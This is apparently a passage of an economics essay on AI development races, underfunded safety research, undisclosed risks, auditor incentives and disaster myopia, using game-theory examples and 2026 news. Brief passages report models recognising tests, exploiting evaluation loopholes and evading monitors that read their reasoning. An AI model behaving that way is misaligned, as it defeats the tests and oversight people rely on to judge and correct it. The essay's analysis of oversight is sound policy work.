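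A single developer would have no rivals to race, but it would still ignore most of the harm to everybody else. Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist releases its product at the right time for society only if

(harm it doesn't pay for ÷ harm it pays for) = (customers' benefit ÷ its profit)

For a $1 trillion firm that could cause $100 trillion of damage, the left side is 99. The firm would be too willing to release early unless customers gained 99 times as much as it did. A merger would also not reduce competition from foreign developers.

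### Publishing discoveries and sharing the prize

Gan shows that if each developer immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, developers would slow down as much as they would under a common rule. Nobody could get ahead, so there would be no race. Each developer's research would also advance all the others' models, so the developer would have to account for all the danger its research added.

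This result depends on complete and immediate publication. A developer that published its discoveries six months late would have a six-month lead, and one that kept some of its research secret could still race. Foreign rivals could also use the published work, a possibility the model leaves out. Criminals could use it too, and a discovery that makes an AI system more capable may be dangerous in their hands even if it no longer gives any company an advantage.

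Another option, proposed in *Strategic Preemption*, is to make losing less painful by having the winner share its gains with the loser. In the example above, the suicide region disappears only if the loser gets about 48 per cent of the AI's value. A token payment would therefore change little, and a winner with overwhelming power might refuse to pay at all.

### What one careful developer can achieve

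Companies can evidently give up some speed voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how well its goals match what its developers intend. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

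But a six-week delay is a small part of what would be needed in Gan's model. If one of the three developers arrived six weeks later and the others didn't respond, the risk would fall from 75 to about 74 per cent. Even if one developer almost stopped its capability research, its rivals would still devote 35 per cent of their computing power to such research, down from 50 per cent. The risk would fall to 57 per cent, a reduction only 27 per cent as large as the one from a common rule.

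When one developer shows restraint, its rivals may not slow down. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint makes them slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of a developer's value, and speed up if it is small. In the main example, these effects exactly balance, so rivals don't change their pace. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic because, in their model, a firm that convincingly commits to being careful leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

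Many people at the companies think acting alone isn't enough. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the U.S. government to support an international system for slowing AI development. According to The Decoder, the signatories, who include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, state that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

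### Limits for every developer

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed a way to measure a common limit. Developers would track perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would agree on a series of limits and promise not to cross each one until they could better understand and monitor their models. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. Pachocki acknowledges that this gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress, but says that shared safety measures are more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

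On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI can become. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up. This resembles the restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms let capability advance only as fast as safety.

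Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He offered to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's figures, but said that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A developer could stay under the limit while putting more effort into that stage, so the race would continue in a part of training that nobody was measuring.

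Rules that cover only safety work can have a similar flaw. If every developer in Gan's model had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, they would race harder, and the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent. If a common rule covered research as well, the risk would be about 4 per cent. Gan therefore expects the voluntary White House Accord, which covers safety controls but not speed, to do little to slow the race.

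A voluntary limit on speed has a different problem, because each developer would gain by breaking it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a limit could still hold if the danger were high enough and rivals could quickly see and respond to a violation. Publishing perplexity figures might help, but only if outsiders could trust the figures and they covered unreleased models.

An agreement to slow down could also conflict with competition law, which normally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Gan notes that U.S. authorities weigh the benefits of joint safety standards against the harm to competition, and argues that they can treat limits on research differently from agreements on prices. Companies might still use safety as an excuse to protect their profits, but they might also sincerely want common rules. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that would like to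 be more careful can be if its rivals have to be careful too.

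## Safety research that rivals can use

A common limit on speed would give safety research more time, but someone would still have to pay for the research. If a developer finds a better way to test or control its models, its rivals may soon use it too. Economists call this a spillover, a benefit from one firm's research that reaches others who did not pay for it. When spillovers are large, research has low appropriability, meaning that the firm doing it can capture little of the value it creates.

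### Why knowledge is hard to sell

In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (Nelson, 2006), the economist Richard Nelson looks back on his 1959 paper, which treated the shortage of basic research as a market failure. The 1959 paper also argued that universities and public laboratories are usually better places for such research than companies, because they are more likely to make their findings fully public.

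Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why markets underfund research. Knowledge can cost a lot to produce but very little to pass on. Society gains most from a discovery if everyone can use it for free, but then no company has a financial reason to pay for the research.

A discovery is also harder to sell than a machine. Buyers can't judge what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Anyone who does buy it can pass it on. Patents solve only part of the problem. If a researcher finds that a certain metal resists heat, other inventors will try chemically similar metals, and no patent system could charge each of them the right amount for the hint. Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Arrow concluded that companies will do too little research, especially basic research, whose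 results are useful mainly for further research.

Suppose a new safety method would cost $1 billion to develop and be worth $0.6 billion to each of five AI developers, or $3 billion in total. If rivals can copy the method for free, the company that creates it loses $0.4 billion, so nobody creates it. That company would break even if each of its four rivals paid $0.1 billion, but they have no reason to pay for something they can copy.

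The five developers could instead split the cost, paying $0.2 billion each. If one dropped out and copied the result, the other four would still gain by paying $0.25 billion each. The group can keep shrinking until two developers are left. Each then pays $0.5 billion for a net gain of $0.1 billion, and neither can leave without ending the project. Two developers might therefore fund the method, but every developer would prefer to be one of the three that pay nothing, so the project could stall while they all wait for others to fund it.

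### How large spillovers are

Research can also hurt other firms. If a company invents a better product, its competitors may learn from it but also lose customers. Companies might even do too much research if most of the reward came from taking each other's business.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the benefits that a company's research brings to other companies from the losses it causes competitors. They used patents to measure how similar U.S. companies' technologies were, and sales to measure how directly the companies competed. Changes in tax breaks for research helped them distinguish cause from coincidence. The benefits were larger than the losses, and the return to society was at least twice the return to the company that did the research.

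*Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) repeated the analysis with data up to 2015 and nearly three times as many companies.

| | Yearly return to society | Yearly return to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | 55.0% | 20.7% |
| Lucking and colleagues | 57.7% | 13.6% |

The newer figures come from two short sums:

return to society = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%

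return to the firm = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 13.6%

The median company has $2.345 of yearly output for each dollar in its stock of past research. To find the yearly gains from another dollar of research, multiply that ratio by 0.015 for the company's own output, 0.231 for other firms' output, and 0.043 for business taken from competitors. If the company adds $100 to its research stock, the economy therefore gains about $58 a year and the company about $14. Only about $3.50 of the company's gain comes from producing more, and the other $10 or so comes at competitors' expense.

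This split matters for AI safety because some safety research attracts no customers. If such research were otherwise like the average project, it would return about 3.5 per cent a year to the firm instead of 13.6. But AI developers may spend too much on capability research, because they compete for the same customers and try to overtake one another.

The calculation treats all companies as the same size and equally connected, and assumes that half of the value competitors lose reflects lower output. It also covers all kinds of research at listed U.S. companies, not AI safety in particular. Sales figures would not show the value of preventing a disaster that would have hurt people outside the industry. Other estimates vary widely. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), a review of the evidence, puts the total social value of each £1 of research at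 between £5 and £20. There is good evidence that companies capture only a small part of the value of their research, but the share for safety research could be quite different.

### Which safety work pays

How much of the value a developer can capture depends on what the safety work is for.

| Purpose of the work | Who gains | Patents | Secrecy | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making the product more reliable | The developer and its customers | Hard to enforce, because rivals train models in private | Helps until staff leave or rivals work out the method | Brings extra sales |
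| Protecting the industry's reputation | All developers | Royalties discourage rivals from using the method | Leaves the developer exposed to rivals' accidents | Worth little while rivals remain unsafe |
| Preventing a catastrophe | All developers and everyone else | Refusing a licence raises the owner's own risk | Leaves everyone exposed to rivals' models | Brings no sales |

AI models sometimes present invented claims as facts. Trout points out that a company that solved this problem would gain a big advantage over its competitors, so companies have a strong reason to work on it. Safety and product quality often overlap. For example, in 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training models on people's judgements of the models' behaviour. Companies have refined it since because it makes models more useful as well as safer, and it remains central to how they train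 their best models.

A firm finds it harder to profit from a good reputation for the whole industry than from its own. After Three Mile Island, U.S. nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police one another, and it also conducts research and spreads good practice. Sharing safety methods made sense because an operator with excellent methods would still suffer if another plant had an accident.

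The same motive can lead companies to hide failures. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they abruptly did. An AI developer might likewise share a fix with its rivals without disclosing the failure that prompted it.

Companies capture the smallest share of the benefits from safety research that matters only for catastrophes. Trout argues that such research brings no clear or reliable competitive advantage because the disasters are rare and very uncertain. A customer can see whether a model writes better code but can't see that it has become slightly less likely to cause a pandemic, and would get only a tiny part of the benefit from that lower risk.

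### Selling safety to business customers

In Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain, the provider may invest too little in safety. The provider first pays for safety training, and each of its business customers then negotiates a fee for using the AI model. The customers add safety training of their own, then compete with each other for sales. Accidents cost the customers money, so they will pay more for a safer AI model.

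The provider's problem is that it pays for the training before it negotiates the fees. Each negotiation splits the gain from using the model, so the provider receives only a fraction, φ, of what its safety work adds. With a flat subscription fee, and as long as customers do some training themselves,

provider's safety training = (best amount for the industry) × φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

where ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's training carries over to its customers' tasks. If φ and ρ are both one half, the provider does only a quarter of what would be best. Fees that rise with use make the shortfall worse.

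In this case the finished products are just as safe, because customers make up the difference, but each customer pays separately for work the provider could have done once for all of them. Products can be less safe when customers do no training of their own, especially if they don't compete strongly or the provider has little bargaining power. The customers would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates alone. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy to the provider, funded partly by taxing the companies involved, could help.

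The mechanism probably doesn't extend to catastrophic risks, which Tsoy excludes. The provider profits from safety only because accidents are expensive for its customers. A travel agency would pay for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes about cancelled bookings, but it has little reason to pay for one that is less likely to help a terrorist make a pathogen. Tsoy also sketches a version of the model with several providers, in which fees fall but the amount of safety training stays the same. Even in that version, no provider can use another's safety research.

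### When being copied helps the inventor

When several developers could cause the same catastrophe, a developer may want its rivals to copy its safety methods. Suppose each of the five developers in the $1 billion example is worth $1 trillion and accounts for a fifth of the risk, and a catastrophe would wipe out all five. If all of them use the new method, the probability of a catastrophe falls by 0.06 percentage points, which is worth $0.6 billion to each developer. If only the inventor uses it, the probability falls by 0.012 percentage points, which is worth $0.12 billion to the inventor.

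Once the method exists, the inventor gains $0.48 billion by giving it away, but the inventor still wouldn't pay $1 billion to develop it. Nobody develops the method, even though it would be worth $60 billion to society if the catastrophe cost $100 trillion, as in the original worked example.

A patent wouldn't help the inventor much. When one rival adopts the method, the rival and the inventor each gain $0.12 billion from the lower risk. If equal bargaining power leads them to split the total gain evenly, the rival pays nothing. The inventor could threaten to withhold the method, but doing so would cost them both the same amount.

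Spillovers can encourage developers to produce research as well as publish it. At a cost of $0.3 billion, a developer would pay for the method if it expected every rival to use it, but not if it expected to be the only user. It would gain $0.3 billion by paying, but $0.6 billion if a rival paid instead. Developers therefore have a reason to hold back because they benefit whoever pays, not because copying makes the inventor worse off.

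The result changes if the $1 billion method would also bring the inventor $1 billion in profit, but only while it stays secret. The inventor would now develop the method, because it would gain $1.12 billion in total. It would not publish the method, because publishing would sacrifice $1 billion in profit for $0.48 billion in extra safety. The other four developers would carry on as before, and society would get only a fifth of the possible reduction in risk.

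If developers behave like this, they should be most willing to publish research with little commercial value, but they are also least willing to fund it.

A rival that saves money by copying a free safety method may spend it on moving faster, which would undo some of the benefit. The inventor then has less reason to publish than these figures imply.

### Fixed costs and signs of neglect

A new safety method can be unprofitable even if nobody can copy it. Trout points out that much of the cost of safety research comes upfront and doesn't depend on how many customers a company has. Suppose a method costs $1 billion to develop and would save a developer $10 in accident costs per customer. A single developer with 150 million customers would save $1.5 billion and pay for the method. If five developers shared those customers equally, each would save only $0.3 billion, and none would pay for it.

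The evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout cites a 1986 finding by Farber and Martin that companies in more concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, but later work by Simon and Prince contradicted it. Arrow also showed that a monopoly can have less reason to innovate than a newcomer, because a new technology would replace one that already earns the monopoly high profits.

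Trout expects the shortfall to be largest for exploratory research. Small improvements to existing training methods fit easily into a company's plans. But many experts think more powerful AI will require new approaches that need long and uncertain research, such as systems with mathematical guarantees of safety.

The origins of some newer fields fit this prediction only partly. According to Trout, research on controlling untrustworthy AI systems and on testing them for dangerous capabilities began with papers whose main authors worked at non-profit organisations. But a team at OpenAI did much of the early work on how circuits inside neural networks function and published it in 2020, so companies do sometimes fund basic safety research and give away the results.

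Trout argues that developers neglect catastrophic risks, citing reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or did them only after releasing a model. OpenAI also disbanded its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. These cases are worrying, but they don't show that developers cut back on safety research because rivals could copy it. Rushed tests could result from the race to release models, and closing a team doesn't necessarily end all of its work.

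Trout also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers said society should give AI safety research more or much more priority. When the examples of safety research included everyday problems, such as biased decisions, the total hardly changed, but fewer people answered "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that research on catastrophic risks is especially neglected. The difference in wording is fairly weak evidence for that, and the survey measured opinions, not what companies spend.

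Counting each company's safety papers wouldn't settle the matter either, because a developer could do a lot of research and publish almost none of it, or publish everything it finds and still do far too little. A better test would be to compare what companies spend on safety work that also improves their products with what they spend on safety work that doesn't.

### What subsidies and prizes could correct

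In the $1 billion example, a subsidy of slightly more than $0.4 billion would persuade one developer to create the method for preventing catastrophe. This subsidy is less than 1 per cent of what the method is worth to society. The government could require the developer to publish the results, which would matter most for methods with commercial value.

The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) considers serious objections to public funding of research but still concludes that, without it, too little money would go to expanding scientific and technological knowledge. But an ordinary tax break for research would also make capability research cheaper and could speed up the race. A subsidy only for safety research would need a clear definition of it, or developers could relabel work they already planned to do as safety research.

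Prizes avoid some of this problem by paying only for results. A government could offer one for a method that reliably finds flaws that testers have hidden in a model. Rewarding a method for preventing a catastrophe would be much harder, because the catastrophe might never have happened anyway. Arrow also warned that payment by results puts a lot of risk on researchers, who can't insure themselves against failure because insurance would weaken their incentive to succeed.

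Arrow thought that governments or other organisations that don't seek a profit would have to fund some research directly. He also suggested renting equipment to researchers so that individuals could compete with firms for contracts. For AI safety, this could mean giving universities and independent groups computing power and access to advanced models.

Some research may still have to happen close to the companies. Nelson describes how William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley then developed a new theory to explain it. AI researchers face similar puzzles when a new model behaves unexpectedly, and they can't study that behaviour until somebody has built the model.

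Nelson also changed his mind about patents. In 1959 he assumed that nobody could patent basic scientific findings, but U.S. courts later allowed patents on things such as isolated genes. He warns that patents on research tools can slow progress because the patent owners decide who may use the tools. A government that pays for safety research would therefore do well to keep the results open, even if patents would give companies more reason to contribute.

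Developers could also fund research together. Trout sees the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, as a possible first step towards something like the nuclear operators' institute, but thinks it has a long way to go. U.S. car insurers also jointly fund an institute, which rates cars and studies safety features such as headlights that don't dazzle oncoming drivers. A carmaker gains little from such headlights because the people they protect are in other cars, but insurers save money on claims from drivers of both cars.

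Trout thinks that an insurer owned by the AI developers could pay for safety research in the same way. It would probably support better tests for dangerous capabilities, but not new ways of building AI that have no bearing on the models it currently insures. Governments would still have to fund that more speculative work.

None of these schemes makes developers use what the research produces. A free safety method still takes time and computing power to apply, and a developer in a race may decide that it can't spare them.

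## What developers know and outsiders cannot check

Customers, investors and insurers could reward a developer for using the best safety methods only if they can tell which developers use them. Outsiders may lack two kinds of knowledge. Hidden information is a fact about the product, such as whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Hidden effort is what the developer did, such as how long it spent testing the model. An outsider could uncover hidden information by testing the model, but has to look inside the company to find out how careful it was, because a careless developer may build a safe model by luck and a careful one may miss a flaw.

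### Why care may earn no premium

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how hidden information can ruin a market. Sellers of used cars know whether their car is a bad one, a "lemon", but buyers don't. Buyers therefore offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers offer even less.

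Insurance for developers could fail in the same way. Suppose a careless developer has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 0.014 per cent chance. A policy that pays out $20 billion would cost an insurer an average of $400 million a year for the careless developer and $2.8 million for the careful one. An insurer that can't tell them apart, and expects equal numbers of each, has to charge both about $200 million. At that price the careful developer does better without insurance, so only careless developers buy it and the premium rises to $400 million.

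Developers have less reason to be careful when customers can't observe their effort. Suppose customers would pay $100 for a carefully tested model and $90 for a carelessly tested one, and careful testing costs $8 per customer. The testing is worth its cost. But if customers can't tell whether it was done, a developer that skips it saves $8 and can still charge the same price. Customers come to expect this and pay only $90.

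Customers learn about everyday failures from experience. If one chatbot makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 100 conversations and another in 1 of every 1,000, a business will notice the difference within weeks. Catastrophes are too rare for customers to learn about them this way. Suppose an investor thinks a developer is equally likely to be the careful or the careless one in the insurance example. A year without a catastrophe should raise the investor's confidence that the developer is careful from 50 to only 50.5 per cent, and ten such years should raise it to about 55 per cent. Even an investor who reasoned perfectly about rare events could learn no more than this from the record, and people often reason about such events poorly.

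### When silence counts as bad news

Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), gave a reason for optimism that companies will disclose what they know even if no law forces them to. Suppose five developers have risks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per cent, and each can prove its own figure at no cost. If all of them stay silent, investors assume the average, 3 per cent, so the safest developer gains by publishing its figure. Investors then assume an average of 3.5 per cent for the other four, so the developer at 2 per cent publishes too. This continues until only the riskiest developer is silent, and investors can infer that its risk is 5 per cent.

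The argument holds only if outsiders can verify developers' claims. A developer can prove that its model scored well on a public test, but it can't easily prove that it didn't train the model to pass that test, or that the model has no dangerous abilities. If a careless developer can make the same claim as a careful one, investors learn nothing from it. Developers may also have legitimate reasons to stay silent, since details of a dangerous ability could help criminals or rivals.

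Silence is also weaker evidence of high risk if some developers don't know their own risk. Suppose half of all developers have a risk of 1 per cent and half have 5 per cent, but only half of each group has done the tests that would reveal it. Those with good results publish them. The silent group then contains all the developers that didn't test, whose average risk is 3 per cent, and those that got bad results. Investors who reason correctly will assume a risk of about 3.7 per cent for any silent developer. A developer that knows its risk is 5 per cent therefore gains by keeping quiet.

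Liability can discourage developers from testing their systems for dangerous flaws. Under a negligence rule, a court asks whether the developer took reasonable care given what it knew or should have known. An internal report that warned of a flaw could be the victims' best evidence, while a developer that never tested for it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the disaster. Under strict liability, the developer must pay damages even if it did not know about the flaw.

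*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) shows that forcing firms to publish what they know can backfire, because firms may investigate their products more if they can keep bad results to themselves. This problem disappears under strict liability, at least for firms that can pay for the harm they cause. When a catastrophe would cause more harm than the firm could pay for, a duty to disclose probably needs to come with a duty to test.

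### When the developer doesn't know either

Much of the relevant information doesn't exist until somebody runs a test, and even good tests provide little information about rare failures. If a model passes n independent trials without failing, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in n. A million clean trials would still be consistent with about 3 failures per million uses, or 3,000 failures in a billion uses.

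This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell the two apart and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Developers could therefore release a model with dangerous abilities that their tests missed, while honestly reporting that they found none.

Like other safety research, test results are partly a public good, because rivals' models may share the same flaws. A developer that finds a flaw may have to delay its release, while its rivals can use the warning without paying for the tests. Developers will therefore test too little, even if they have nothing to hide.

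### Regulating a developer that knows more

A regulator may not need to know everything a developer knows. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm deciding how far to scale up a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. The firm can't undo any scaling. It and the regulator both learn as the technology grows and as time passes, but the firm may learn more, and the regulator doesn't know how much more.

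They show that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best guarantee in the worst case. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology using only its own information, and forbids the firm to go further. It raises this cap as evidence of safety accumulates and leaves it unchanged after bad news. Below the cap, the firm can do as it likes and pays no tax.

Suppose the next step would bring society $1 trillion if the technology is safe and cost it $20 trillion if it isn't. Society should take the step only if the chance of danger is below about 4.8 per cent. A developer that would gain $300 billion or lose $1 trillion will take it at any chance below 23 per cent. If the regulator thinks the chance is 3 per cent, it will allow the step, but a developer that has privately learned the chance is 30 per cent will stop anyway, which is better for society. Whenever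 the developer wants to go slower than the cap allows, society wants that too, so the developer's extra knowledge can only help.

The guarantee is modest, however. A developer that privately puts the danger at 15 per cent would still go ahead, and the outcome would be no better than if the regulator had decided without knowing the developer's estimate. The cap also blocks a useful step if the regulator thinks the danger is 10 per cent when the developer knows it is 1 per cent.

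Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never have a reason to replace later with a better one. This matters because a developer that expects the rules to change can act to influence them. But the model includes only one firm, and assumes that the firm is always at least as keen to go ahead as society is. The regulator must also be able to see how far the firm has scaled the technology, which is difficult if the firm keeps its best models private.

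### How long rivals can hide their progress

Hidden models also make it harder for rivals to restrain each other. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see each other's progress only after a fixed delay, when a model is released. They work out how long that delay can be before restraint breaks down.

Suppose, as before, that profits grow by 4 per cent a year if both firms race and by 2 per cent if neither advances faster than safety knowledge. Suppose also that each firm discounts future profits at 10 per cent a year, and that its own progress adds twice as much to its profits as its rival's progress subtracts. The longest delay at which the firms can still restrain each other then depends on the yearly risk of disaster from racing.

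| Yearly risk from racing | Longest delay that still allows restraint |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | none, even if progress is visible at once |
| 2.1% | about 8 months |
| 2.5% | about 3.5 years |
| 3% | about 8 years |
| 4% or more | any delay |

AI could make profits grow much faster than this. If every rate in the example were ten times as high, the delays would be a tenth as long, so an 8-month delay would become about three weeks. Transparency matters most when the danger is just high enough to make restraint worthwhile. Developers that disagree about the risk may also disagree about whether a given delay is safe.

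Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators from outside organisations could work inside developers and report on progress before release. They mention METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. This would shorten the delay without requiring a developer to release the model.

### What outsiders could see in late 2026

By late 2026, developers' private models were well ahead of their public ones. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources and reports that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some of these models had been hard to control in tests, and staff disagreed about whether the companies could fix this. Outsiders cannot check whether these fears are justified.

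The main public source on a new model is its system card, in which the developer describes its tests and findings. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which OpenAI disclosed that its new model showed more signs of recognising tests and was sometimes better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This is some evidence that developers volunteer bad news. But the developer chooses the tests and writes the card. It also usually writes the card when it releases the model, so outsiders learn little from system cards about models that the company uses only internally.

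Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised outside checks when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Gan describes the accord's four layers: controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, and the companies don't have to publish what the auditors find.

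The companies later agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

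The U.S. government has a separate framework for testing models before release, but outsiders can't read it. The executive order behind it asks developers for a month of early access to advanced models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued to obtain the framework. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, as Bot Mutiny reports in *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). It did so despite a September agreement with the non-profit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

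The large developers have read the government's framework for reviewing AI models, but open-source developers were mostly left out, as Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. An investor or insurer who hears that a model went through the review can't tell what that involved. There are good reasons to keep some tests secret, since criminals could learn from them and developers could train their models to pass. But the government could publish the standards and procedures while keeping the test questions secret.

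### Auditors paid by the firms they audit

Desai (2026) objects in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal* that the accord doesn't define who may be an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that the audit leaves out the biggest risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but evidence from another industry supports the concern.

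In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), an experiment with 473 plants. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but independent measurements found that 59 per cent did.

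For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit, and the plants cut their emissions. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't fully separate their effects, but it shows that false reports came largely from the auditors' incentives.

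AI developers could pay into a similar fund. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations have the skills to test the most capable models. Auditors also have few customers, so one that upsets any of the accord's six signatories risks losing a sixth of that market.

Repeat checks would work best for hidden effort, since a second auditor could confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised, gave evaluators the same model its staff use, and secured its internal models against theft. Hidden information is harder to check, because no instrument can measure the probability that a model will cause a pandemic the way one can measure smoke from a chimney. Two honest auditors could run the same tests and both miss a danger because the model recognised that it was being tested. An audit also goes out of date when the developer trains a new model. Desai describes a new service for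 AI agents that includes retesting every quarter, but the most capable models may change faster than that.

An accurate audit affects a developer's incentives only if someone with power over the developer sees the results and acts on them. An insurer could charge more after a bad report, and a regulator could forbid the next training run. If the results stay private, the accord leaves the response mainly to the developer and a committee of its own board.

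## Neglect of rare disasters inside firms

A developer's managers can misjudge the risk of a catastrophe even if they have every test result and nothing to hide. If they treat the probability as zero, the firm spends nothing on prevention, however much it would have to pay if one happened.

Smaller errors matter too. The $1 trillion firm in the worked example spends $4.7 billion if it knows the risk is 2 per cent, but nothing if it believes the risk is below about 1.4 per cent.

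### Disaster myopia in banking

In *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, Guttentag and Herring (1986) tried to explain why large banks had lent so much to a few troubled countries before the debt crisis of 1982. Disaster myopia is their term for a tendency to underestimate the chance of a rare and very damaging event. They trace it to two mental shortcuts. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall examples, so a disaster seems less likely the longer it has been since the last one. People also save attention by treating any probability below some low level as zero. A bank's managers therefore lower their estimate of the danger with each quiet year until they stop thinking about it, while the bank takes on more risk.

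A risky investment can go years with few losses, as foreign bonds sold in the United States did in the 1920s. Of about 800 issued that decade, only two had any interruption in payments before it ended, but by 1937, 84 per cent were at least partly in default. Most bankers who remembered this had left by the 1970s, when foreign lending boomed again. After the debt crisis began in 1982, eight of the ten largest U.S. banks disclosed that their loans to five troubled countries exceeded their shareholders' equity.

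Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose a bank sees a 2 per cent chance each year of losing half the value of its foreign loans. It has to charge an extra 1 per cent in interest to cover the expected loss. A rival that ignores the danger can charge less and take its customers, and has an 82 per cent chance of avoiding such a loss for a decade. Guttentag and Herring point out that the careless bank may survive for decades while the prudent one leaves the market. A careful AI developer could be driven out in the same way.

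Many banks also made short-term loans so that they could stop lending at the first sign of trouble, which gave them less reason to study the danger in advance. But a country can't repay all its lenders at once, so this plan fails when every bank tries it. An AI developer that plans to pause when its tests reveal a serious danger is relying on a similar plan, which may fail if the warning comes late or its rivals carry on.

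Guttentag and Herring admit that nobody can prove disaster myopia, even after a crash, because a bank might have judged the odds correctly and been unlucky. Banks that expect a government rescue, or pay managers for short-term profits, may also take too much risk without misjudging the odds. A careful statistician would also lower their estimate of the risk after a long quiet period, so a falling estimate isn't a mistake in itself.

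### A disaster that nobody has in mind

*Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2012) models a related error, in which people leave out a possibility altogether. In the model, the economy is most likely to grow, less likely to have a downturn, and least likely to fall into a recession. People consider only the two most likely outcomes, so they ignore the recession.

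Suppose an asset would pay $90 in a downturn but only $40 in a recession. Banks could sell $40 of completely safe securities backed by this asset. If everybody forgets about recessions, banks sell $90 of securities as safe instead, and in a recession the buyers get back only 44 cents on the dollar.

Bad news can then cause an overreaction. Suppose the true chance of a recession is 9 per cent, and bad news raises it to 12 per cent, slightly above the chance of a downturn. People now think about growth and recession, and forget the downturn. In their minds, the chance of a recession jumps from zero to about 14 per cent, and they rush to sell.

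The model fits some features of the 2007 mortgage crisis. Investors knew that house prices could fall, but few professionals expected them to fall so fast, and the rating agencies largely failed to model how much such a fall would hurt the highest-rated securities.

A developer could neglect rare disasters even with a large risk department. If its managers plan for bad advice and stolen data but never consider losing control of a model, they will release models they would otherwise have held back. A few warnings may not change this. *Neglected Risks: The Psychology of Financial Crises* presents a model in which a few pieces of bad news don't change investors' minds, but enough of them cause a sudden and radical change.

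### Reading the odds and learning from experience

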